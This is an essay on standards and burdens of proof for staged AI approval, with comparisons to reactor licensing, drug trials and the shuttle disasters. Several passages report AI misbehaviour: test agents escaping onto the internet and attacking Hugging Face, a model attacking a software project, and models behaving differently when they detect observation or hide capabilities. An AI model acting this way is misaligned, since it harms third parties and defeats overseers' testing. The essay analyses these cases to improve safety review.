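Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe to use internally, and a first review passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. That leaves 72 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, so a model that reaches the second review is about 95% likely to be safe. To raise that to 99%, the developer needs new evidence that is 5.5 times as likely to appear for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Without the first review, the evidence would have to be about 25 times as likely. A standard that rises from stage to stage may therefore require less new work than it seems to, provided the developer doesn't count the first review's evidence twice. The first review also helps less if the safety claim has changed, because evidence that a model was safe to train may be only weak evidence that it is safe to release.

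A strict standard at the last stage can also justify a strict one at the first. Kaplow notes that if most legal cases of some kind will fail later, the cost of continuing them is largely wasted. Similarly, a developer who can't imagine any evidence that would justify releasing a planned model has little reason to train it, unless the model would be worth training for internal use alone.

In *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2017) sets out the theory formally and finds that the best rule for an early stage differs in kind from the best rule for the last one. His rules for lawsuits don't reduce to a target probability, partly because they must also account for deterrence. Approvals are simpler, though he adds that real ones often combine features of both, since the prospect of refusal also influences which drugs companies try to develop.

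The legal comparison doesn't hold for the risks of continuing. Moving a lawsuit to the next stage takes time and money, and the defendant may suffer for it, but the disputed act has already happened. An AI model can do new harm at the next stage, so a reviewer can't approve it without proper scrutiny in the early stages on the grounds that the real decision comes later.

### Building a reactor before proving it safe

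When companies began to build commercial reactors, nuclear regulators had to decide how much proof of safety to demand at an early stage. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) was about a fast breeder reactor, a new type that would produce more fuel than it used. The Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build it on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American reactors, gave the company a provisional permit to build the reactor but not run it. The Commission's own safety advisers had been "at best noncommittal" about whether it would be safe. Three trade unions objected, and the Commission held hearings for much of 1957 before confirming the permit.

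The Commission's regulations required a safety finding at each of two stages. Before construction, the Commission needed enough information for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk to the public. Before operation, it needed reasonable assurance about the final design of the specific reactor. The Commission acknowledged that the assurance it accepted for a construction permit would not be enough for an operating licence. A federal appeals court held that the two findings had to be equally firm, and cancelled the construction permit.

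The Supreme Court restored it. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress had set up a step-by-step procedure in which the first finding, by definition, relied on incomplete information. Reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve problems that looked unsolvable, "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". This is an argument about V, since some of the evidence would exist only if construction went ahead. It also mattered to Brennan that the congressional committee overseeing the Commission had known about the practice for years and left it alone.

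The majority said the Commission had to make a finding at the first stage about how safe the reactor would be in operation, even though pouring concrete endangers hardly anyone outside the building site. Even with an operating licence, the company would have to increase the power gradually, with a public hearing at each step.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought the full safety finding had to come before construction or it would never really come. Once the company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", because the company would want to save its investment and no agency would want to be responsible for an expensive reactor that could not be used. He pointed out that the Commission itself admitted nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive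 material.

Both sides of the industry debate foresaw this in 1954, when Congress was considering the law. Senator Humphrey warned that a company with a half-finished investment would put the Commission under pressure to let it operate. Witnesses for the power companies complained that a company could spend a fortune on a reactor and then not get permission to run it. The majority answered both concerns by saying that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment when it decided on the operating licence.

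Douglas was describing political and psychological pressure, but money already spent would lower the standard even for an unbiased regulator. Suppose a reactor costs 60 units to build and running it brings a benefit of 100, but an unsafe reactor also does 2,000 units of harm. Before construction, approving a safe reactor gains 40, and approving an unsafe one loses 1,960 (the harm plus the building cost, minus the benefit). The required probability that the reactor is safe is therefore 1,960/2,000, or 98%. After construction, the 60 can't be recovered. Running a safe reactor now gains 100 and running an unsafe one loses 1,900, so the required probability falls to 95%. The acceptable chance that the reactor is unsafe has risen from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20 only because the company has spent its money. Kaplow's point about trials follows the same logic.

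By this arithmetic, a regulator who ignores the investment will sometimes scrap a finished reactor that was worth running. The majority's rule still seems better to me, because a regulator who counted the investment would let applicants lower the standard they must meet by spending more. A company that knows its investment won't count also has a reason to resolve its most serious doubts before it starts building.

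Officials may not be able to ignore a finished reactor, and Douglas's worry becomes more serious as the possible harm grows. For ordinary internal use in the table, suppose that staff dependence on the model and customers' awareness of it add a 1 in 200 chance that the company will wrongly release it. The harm from a wrongful release is 199, so K is about 1, and the required probability for internal use rises from 99% to 99.995%. Even that small amount of pressure outweighs anything the company could learn about whether the release would be safe.

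The Commission later licensed the Lake Erie reactor, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, though without a serious release of radiation. We can't tell from one accident whether the momentum Douglas feared contributed to it.

An AI developer can't treat a training run like the construction of a reactor. A reactor without fuel can't melt down, so almost all of the danger in allowing construction lies in K. A partly trained model may already have dangerous abilities, and somebody could steal it, so training has an A of its own. The comparison also makes the developer's decision look more impartial than it is, because the Commission had not paid for the reactor, whereas an AI company that approves its own next step has paid for the last one. The gradual increase in a reactor's power after licensing is a better match, since a developer can give a model more users and more access bit by bit, as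 long as it keeps control of the weights.

### Testing a drug before proving that it works

A company with a new drug needs much less evidence to try it on a few volunteers than to sell it. The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, can stop a Phase 1 study, usually the first test in people, by putting it on "clinical hold". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), it can do this if the volunteers would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the investigators aren't qualified, if the brochure that describes the drug to them is misleading or badly incomplete, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks.

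The last of these grounds means that a company can't start a study just because its risks are unknown. The FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, an archived page from its drug centre's handbook, explains that the centre uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study can go ahead without unreasonable risk. The centre has 30 days after the application to raise the problem. Within those limits, the FDA leaves a good deal to the company. When it explained its trial rules, it said it would defer to companies on the design of Phase 1 studies.

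Selling the drug requires much more evidence than starting a first trial. A first trial can begin if the FDA does nothing for 30 days, but the drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it. To get approval, the company must show that the drug is safe for the use on its label. It must also provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works, which it doesn't have to show before a first trial.

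All the terms in the formula point the same way here. A first trial typically involves a few dozen people under medical supervision, so A is small compared with the harm a bad drug could do to millions of customers. V is large, since animal tests are an unreliable guide to what a drug does in people and somebody eventually has to take it. K is small because stopping is fairly easy. During a hold, no new volunteers may receive the drug, and those already taking it normally come off it. If the FDA ends its permission for the trials altogether, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to recall or otherwise deal with all unused supplies. (Withdrawing a drug that is already on sale is harder.)

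The two stages differ partly because the company has to prove different things. Before the first trial, it must show that the volunteers won't face an unreasonable risk, and before sale, that the drug works and is safe enough for patients in general. The second claim would need far more evidence even if the regulator demanded the same confidence in both. In the reactor case, the claim also changed along with the required confidence, since the first finding was about a general type of reactor and the second about a finished design. Anyone who borrows these systems for AI should set the claim and the required probability separately at each stage.

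Drug trials are a poor guide to AI in several respects. Most of the danger in an early drug trial falls on volunteers who agreed to it, while an AI model that escaped or leaked during testing could hurt people who had never heard of it. Unlike a drug, a capable model might act even while it is locked away, or detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test is over. Developers also often continue to train a model, or give it new tools, after they have tested it, whereas the drug that goes on sale is the same substance the volunteers took. The developer therefore learns less from the early stages about the later ones, and V is smaller than it would be for a drug.

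### Arrests and modified organisms

American police can briefly stop somebody on reasonable suspicion of a crime. They need probable cause, a stronger standard, to make an arrest, and the state needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict. The standards rise with the harm a mistake can do, from a few lost minutes to years in prison, and the early steps often produce the evidence that settles the case. Early mistakes can still do great harm. Kaplow observes that merely continuing an investigation can ruin lives even when the case has no merit, and that dropping a good case weakens deterrence. A standard that rises with each stage makes sense in criminal procedure because the gravest step always comes last. In AI development the gravest step can come earlier, so a company that copied this pattern would require too little proof before letting a model automate its research. Police can also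 release a suspect they arrested by mistake, which undoes most of the harm, while a developer may have no way to undo what a model did during an internal test.

A 2001 European Union directive applies a "step by step" principle to genetically modified organisms. Researchers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can. Nobody may put such an organism on the market without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework* describes separate procedures for research trials and commercial release. The directive's preamble gives no figure for how sure anyone must be before the next step. It does recognize that the effects of a release on the environment "may be irreversible", which makes it closer to the problem of downloadable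 weights than the other precedents. The comparison fails when the weights are released, because a plant breeder can sow one field and learn from it before sowing a thousand, but a developer can't publish weights to only a small part of the world. Anyone who downloads them can pass them on. The developer can first study the model behind a controlled service, but that won't show what people would do once they could retrain it and remove its safeguards. To study that, the developer has to imitate attackers on its own computers before publishing the weights.

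## Who has to prove what, and who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose a regulator requires a 95% probability that a model is safe to release. The regulator can tell the developer to show that the model is at least 95% likely to be safe, or tell critics to show that it is more than 5% likely to be unsafe. If the reviewer can put a probability on the safety claim, both instructions lead to the same decision. A model that is 93% likely to be safe is 7% likely to be unsafe, so it fails either way.

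Anyone who sets the required probability by weighing the harm each kind of error would cause has already decided who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Problems arise when a regulator keeps the 95% threshold but requires critics to prove danger to that standard, because the developer then wins every doubtful case.

Who must prove the claim still affects who looks for evidence. It also gives a reviewer a rule to follow when they can't put a number on the claim.

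### Grounds for placing a burden

Page lists the traditional grounds for assigning the burden of proof, drawn from a standard handbook on evidence. The burden usually falls on the side that wants to change the status quo. It may also fall on the side that has easier access to the facts or is making the more unusual claim, and courts sometimes appeal to convenience or fairness. No ground consistently takes priority over the others, and another textbook concluded that no satisfactory test exists. Page disagrees and thinks burdens should be assigned to minimize the expected loss from the decision.

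If the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a change, the result depends on what counts as the status quo. Before release, the rule seems to favour AI's critics, because the developer wants the change. Once the model is on sale, a regulator or critic who wants it withdrawn is asking for the change. Developers can also describe steady progress as the status quo, which makes a pause the change. The rule therefore gives an advantage to whoever acts first. A licensing law settles the matter by forbidding a step until somebody approves it, so the developer always has to ask.

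If the burden of proof goes to whoever has the best access to the facts, it usually goes to the developer, which holds the weights, the training data and test results that nobody else has seen. A regulator has whatever it can make the developer hand over, and an outside critic has the public version of the model. The developer is not always the first to know, however. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

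The developer's access to evidence is mainly a reason to make the developer produce it, but it also bears on who should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. Requiring the developer to prove safety makes an untested danger count against it, whereas the developer can gain by not running a test if a regulator has to prove danger.

The side with the most evidence can't always produce more easily. A critic needs only one successful attack to show that a filter can fail, while the developer may need thousands of unsuccessful ones to show that it rarely does. A government may already know from classified work which steps in making a weapon are hard. It makes sense to ask critics for specific doubts and governments for what they know about threats, and to leave most of the testing to developers.

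Who bears the burden of persuasion should depend mainly on which default does less harm, which is again the comparison of A and R. If a system's failure could kill many people, waiting is usually the less harmful mistake, so the developer should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. If a model only drafts advertisements, the regulator or critic who wants to block it should have to give a reason.

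Each side can argue that the other is making the unusual claim and so should have to prove it. It is unusual to claim that software might kill everyone, but also to claim that engineers can safely run a system that outperforms them and that they don't fully understand. This argument deserves little weight because there is so short a record to judge from.

When the evidence is exactly balanced, the legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Page quotes, would leave the loss with the person who suffered it, because moving money between the parties costs something and achieves nothing. That is reasonable for a past injury, but it doesn't help with a decision about future harm, where doing nothing may be the worse mistake.

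### How the burden of production moves

In a hypothetical case, a developer that wants to release a model to the public must show a 95% probability that a filter will stop the model from giving hackers serious help.

The developer has to present evidence first, because a reviewer with no evidence would refuse approval. It reports that a red team tried 2,000 times to get past the filter and never succeeded. The reviewer now thinks the safety claim is 96% likely to be true, so anyone who objects has to produce evidence. A critic shows that 3 of 20 requests translated into Welsh get past the filter. She hasn't proved that the model is dangerous, but she doesn't have to. The reviewer lowers the estimate to 70%, and the developer will now lose unless it responds. It retrains the filter and reports that none of 3,000 new requests in 40 languages got through. The critic has no further evidence.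 The reviewer settles on 92% because the first red team may have missed other problems.

The reviewer should refuse, because the developer had the burden of persuasion throughout and 92% falls short of the required 95%. That holds even though the developer answered the only specific objection and nobody showed that the model was unsafe.

A developer might fairly complain that critics could keep raising doubts for ever. The reviewer can prevent that by asking for doubts specific enough to test, like the one about Welsh. A general remark that filters sometimes fail shouldn't change the reviewer's estimate, which should already allow for that.

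### Challenger and Columbia

An organization can assign the burden of proof correctly in its written rules and still reverse it under pressure. Before each space shuttle launch, NASA required its contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints would be too stiff to seal in time. They didn't want to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

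The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on the 53-degree flight, but also on a flight at 75 degrees. Asked on the conference call to quantify his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't. One NASA official said the recommendation not to launch appalled him. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

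Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. But that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Boisjoly also called the meeting a complete reversal of the usual position. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

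The engineers had said that the cold raised the risk, but they had to show that the seals would fail. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who worked on the joints, says in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that proving this was impossible. Thiokol's contract also imposed a $10 million penalty if its boosters caused a delay.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, said he always probed the basis of a contractor's recommendation, which is reasonable. Another NASA official on the call said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission that NASA had judged the temperature data inconclusive, and he agreed that much of it was. If Thiokol had still needed to show that its rockets were ready, inconclusive data would have stopped the launch.

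The commission's own finding about the burden of proof concerned a separate problem, ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and concluded that ice didn't cause the accident. But it still criticized NASA for seeming to expect Rockwell to prove that a launch would be dangerous, when NASA should have required proof that it would be safe.

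In January 2003, foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers asked who had a "mandatory requirement" for the pictures, and the engineers never got them. To show that they needed the pictures, the engineers would have had to show that the damage was dangerous, which was hard to do without pictures. Columbia broke up on its way home, and its crew of seven died. Investigators found that managers had made the engineers produce evidence that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

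Managers had also taken comfort from earlier flights that lost foam and came back. Before the previous mission, a NASA safety office had estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. Investigators found that foam had come off there on about one flight in ten.

Nobody at NASA announced a new rule on either occasion, and a reviewer at an AI company probably won't find a reversal of the burden of proof written down either. The signs are in how people treat doubts. Testers who object to a release have to quantify their worry, while its supporters don't have to quantify their confidence. People record the evidence as "inconclusive" in the minutes and keep the release date. Somebody points out that the last model had the same flaw and nothing terrible happened. A team that asks for more access to the model is told to show first that there is a problem. A tester who says "we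 can't confirm that this is safe" is recorded as having no objection, much as Rockwell was.

Any of these can be innocent. A quick check is to ask the person in charge what would happen if no more evidence arrived. If the model would be released anyway, the objectors have the burden of persuasion, whatever is written in the safety policy.

### Should AI companies have to prove safety?

*Shifting the burden of proof* (Wasil, 2023) argues that developers should show that their models are safe and that a government body should review the evidence, much as the FDA does for drugs. Some people interested in testing AI models thought at the time that companies should be free to release a model as long as independent testers found nothing wrong with it. Wasil called this dangerous.

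His main reason is that wrongly approving an AI system could destroy humanity, while wrongly refusing one would delay safe AI by a few years or decades. He also doubts that tests will detect every danger, especially in a model with reasons to hide what it can do, and he expects developers to have more money, expertise and access than outside testers.

The doubt about tests is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an audit catches half of all dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model is dangerous is still

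(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 11%.

An audit that caught 90% of dangerous models would bring it down to about 2.4%. If companies may release any model that passes an audit, the standard of proof depends on the audit's quality, and a worse audit makes approval easier.

Developers' advantage in resources is a good reason to make them produce the evidence. That advantage also lets them choose which evidence to show, so a reviewer would still want outside testers.

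Several readers objected to Wasil's proposal. One thought that requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt amounted to banning AI development, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Another preferred the term "burden of evidence", because in practice a developer would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into red-teaming and found no problems.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "proof", because a developer can have the burden of persuasion without having to provide certainty. But the objection would remain with a different word, because for some systems no available evidence would reach even 90%, and Wasil's policy would ban those systems for now. He comes close to accepting this. He admits that nobody can say concretely what evidence would be enough, and he wants to err on the side of caution until companies develop better tests. His position is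 defensible if wrongful approval is as bad as he thinks.

Another reader worried that strict rules might stop a responsible company from building advanced AI first and leave the field to less responsible ones. This is plausible for a voluntary promise or a law in one country, but less convincing for a rule that covers every developer, since careless ones should find it hardest to show that their models are safe. Either way, the worry concerns how much good a refusal does when others go ahead, which affects A and R. It gives no reason for someone other than the developer to produce the evidence.

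Readers also disagreed about whether the FDA is a good model for AI regulation. One preferred aviation regulators, because the FDA has kept safe and effective drugs from patients. Another replied that aviation regulators have an easier job, because too much caution about aircraft mostly costs money and draws few complaints, while too much caution about drugs can lead to deaths. An AI regulator would probably hear complaints about both too much caution and too little, as the FDA does.

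### How much evidence a government needs before it acts

Advocates of a law that puts the burden on developers must first persuade a legislature to pass it, and supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" want a high standard of evidence at this stage too. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence but warn that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. They think regulation should first aim to find and study the risks. They list 15 goals for such rules and argue that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do much more to meet them.

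A high standard of proof can prevent people from getting the evidence they need to meet it. Developers hold much of the evidence, and a government that won't make them share it until it has seen evidence of danger may wait a very long time. NASA engineers had the same problem when they wanted images to check the space shuttle Columbia for damage but were expected to show a need for the images first.

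The historical comparison is weaker because tobacco and fossil fuels are both cases where the alarm proved justified, and a fair test would include false alarms. By 1965, the U.S. Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was resisting existing evidence. For the worst AI risks, much of the case still consists of forecasts and of incidents far smaller than the feared catastrophe. Someone who wants better evidence before an expensive ban may have a point, even if industry lobbyists say the same thing.

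Much of the dispute can be resolved by letting the standard of proof vary with the proposed rule. A needless reporting requirement wastes some staff time, while a needless ban could delay medical progress by years. If failing to require reports about a real danger is 19 times as bad as requiring them needlessly, a government should require them when there is at least a 5% chance that the danger is real. A ban would usually need stronger evidence of danger, which the reports might provide.

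### In court, the challenger has to prove the danger

Congress had not regulated AI when Swenson reported on the industry in November (*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Without a law requiring developers to get approval first, people who think the next models are too dangerous can try to stop them in court, but they then carry the burden of proof.

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want an order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best systems on that date. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems run the research into more capable ones.

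In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits must prove their case by the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not. They have that burden even though their claim that the companies "have no realistic plan" to prevent further harm sounds like a demand that the companies prove their products safe.

The nonprofits don't necessarily have to show that a catastrophe is that likely. In Page's example of a negligence case, a precaution would have cost $1,000 and an accident would do $5,000 of harm. The plaintiff only needs to convince the court that the chance of an accident was above 20%, because the expected harm would then exceed the cost of the precaution. Page thinks nuisance, which the nonprofits also allege, works in a similar way. If the California court agreed, a small chance of catastrophe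 might be enough, but the nonprofits would still have to establish that chance.

The nonprofits suing to stop five companies from building their next AI systems can't see inside those companies, so they rely on public incidents and statements by the companies' leaders. The incidents include a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Quoting the defendants is a sensible way around the lack of access, but Amodei was talking about AI in general, not the systems the nonprofits want to stop. The lawsuit may let the nonprofits demand internal documents, which would make the companies produce some of the missing evidence.

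Government lawyers start from the same position. The California Attorney General is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and he makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. His task is easier in one respect, because the attack has already happened.

A successful lawsuit could still shift the burden of proof to the developer for the future. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) also covers suits by eight states, which want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. To get such an order, the states would first have to win under the ordinary rule that plaintiffs must prove their case. OpenAI would then probably have to persuade the court that its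 models are aligned, and doubts about alignment would count against it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, calls for companies to commission outside safety checks. As EconoTimes notes, it sets no sanction, so a company loses nothing under it if a check is inconclusive.

If the judge in San Francisco can't tell whether the next models are too dangerous, the nonprofits lose and the companies can carry on. Under a licensing law that put the burden of proof on developers, the companies would have to stop if the evidence were equally unclear.

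## Judging whether the evidence meets the standard

A required probability of 95% sets how convincing a developer's evidence has to be, but not how much evidence to collect. If the safety claim is that a failure happens less often than a stated limit, and the developer can test for it repeatedly, a short formula gives the number of tests needed. Most safety cases also contain claims that nobody can test this way, so a reviewer has to judge the whole argument.

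### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a developer claims that its filter lets through fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Testers try 50 times and never succeed. A filter that let through 1 in 100 would block all 50 attempts with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the result is weak evidence for the claim. The same filter would block all of 299 attempts only about 5% of the time.

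Let q be the limit on the failure rate and c the level of confidence. A system that fails at rate q gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)^n. The tester wants that probability to be no more than 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure rate claimed to be below | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
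|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing that a failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. A developer can therefore report very high confidence in a loose limit with fewer trials than it would need to establish a much tighter one.

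"95% confidence" means that a system at the limit or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The standard concerns the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the reviewer believed before the test. Suppose a reviewer thinks the filter either never fails or fails 1 time in 100. If the two seemed equally likely at first, 299 trials without a failure raise the probability that the filter never fails to 95%. If that probability was only 20% at first, the same trials raise it to 83%, which would not meet a 95% standard.

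The test can also reject good systems. A filter that fails 1 time in 1,000 is ten times better than claimed, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and being rejected. Allowing one failure in 473 trials gives the same 95% confidence and cuts that chance to about 8%, so extra testing can reduce the risk of rejecting good systems without increasing the risk of approving bad ones.

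The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of permitted failures in advance. If a filter fails 1 time in 100, a developer that keeps running batches of 299 trials until one comes out clean has about an even chance of succeeding within 14 batches. Fixing the filter after each failure doesn't solve this, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble.

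### Rates too low to test

A failure rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts. A filter that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 attempts. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in a million, and showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure, which an automated tester might manage. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case limits the chance of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 30 million years of use without such a disaster.

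Aircraft engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

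Butler and Finelli also ask whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they fix. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. Even on the generous assumption that this trend continued indefinitely, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because engineers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and removing the rest improves the program less and less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

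With a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Similarly, a tiny chance of disaster each time an AI model is used becomes a substantial one over billions of uses.

Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. They doubted that many real systems would qualify, because systems that act rarely usually do more work on each input and somebody still has to check the answers. An AI model that approves a few large payments a month might qualify, but an agent that spends days on each task would not.

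Computers have become much faster since 1993, so testers can now simulate far more use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concede this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, but say the doubt moves to whether the test equipment works and whether the method for deciding which answers are correct can be trusted. (They also object to being credited with a fixed limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.) Testers often use one language model to mark another's answers, so the doubt moves to the marking model. If it detects only half of all failures, testers need about twice as many trials with no detected failures to support the same claim. More trials won't reveal a kind of failure that the marking model never detects.

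### Tests that share a flaw

The formula assumes that trials are a fair sample of real use and that they succeed or fail independently. The imaginary red team in the last section tried 2,000 times to get past a filter and never succeeded, which supports a failure rate for the filter below about 1 in 670 with 95% confidence. A critic then got 3 of 20 requests through by writing them in Welsh. The red team had calculated its bound correctly, but the bound applied only to requests like the ones it had tried. Misuse is especially hard to sample because attackers who learn that Welsh works will switch to it.

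A flaw that affects every trial puts a ceiling on what testing can achieve. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that a safety claim is 50% likely to be true, and that there is a 2% chance that the test equipment is broken in a way that always reports success. Even after a million clean trials, the probability that the claim is false is still

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 2%.

More tests can't raise the reviewer's confidence above 98%, so the developer can't meet a 99% standard by running them. Spending a day checking the equipment would be more useful than running another million trials.

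A test of an AI model may be flawed because the model recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test in which a Claude model attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they are better behaved in general or just behave better when they think somebody is watching. Running the same test ten times as often would measure that rate more precisely, but it wouldn't answer this question.

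*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes a study in which the AI lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to work for. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously, and reason longer and more critically, when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. A developer who finds no remarks about tests in a model's reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

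Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. These samples would help support a claim about current behaviour. Steinhardt objects that sampling doesn't anticipate new problems, and a release decision is mostly about situations that haven't happened yet.

### Combining the claims

A safety case that relies partly on monitoring might need three claims: the monitor notices harmful actions, staff respond in time, and the shutdown works. Suppose each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent. The probability that all three are true is then 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the argument falls short of a 95% standard even though each claim meets it.

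Now suppose all three claims are true if the model hasn't tampered with the company's computers and false if it has, and that there is a 95% chance it hasn't. The probability that all three are true is then 95%, because they can only be false together.

Shared assumptions are good only when the argument depends on every claim. If the three claims were backups, so that any one of them was enough to keep the system safe, sharing an assumption would be very bad.

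| | All three claims needed | Any one claim is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | 85.7% | 99.99% |
| One shared assumption | 95% | 95% |

Suppose three safeguards each have a 1 in 20 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 20 if they rest on a shared assumption and so fail together. Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, which suggests independent backups, so a reviewer should ask what could defeat all the layers at once.

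Most real claims overlap partly, but a reviewer doesn't need to know how much to get a lower limit on the probability that they are all true. The reviewer can add up the doubts about each claim. If three claims each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15%, so the probability that all three are true is at least 85%. This limit holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues describe the "sum of doubts" method as assuming independent claims. Multiplying the probabilities does require independence.

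One worked example uses part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which argues that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This part has seven components, including the assumption that the company wouldn't pause between steps. If the components are given invented probabilities of 60% to 90%, multiplying them gives about 17% confidence in the argument, and adding up the doubts instead leaves no assurance. To reach 95% confidence, every component would have to be about 99.3% likely. To reach 99%, each would have to be nearly 99.9% likely, and the full safety case has many more components.

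These methods lower a developer's score when it writes down an assumption it had previously left unstated, because doing so adds a new doubt, even though the system is as safe as before. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It lets assessors adjust the numbers by hand to allow for this, but then the result depends on the assessor.

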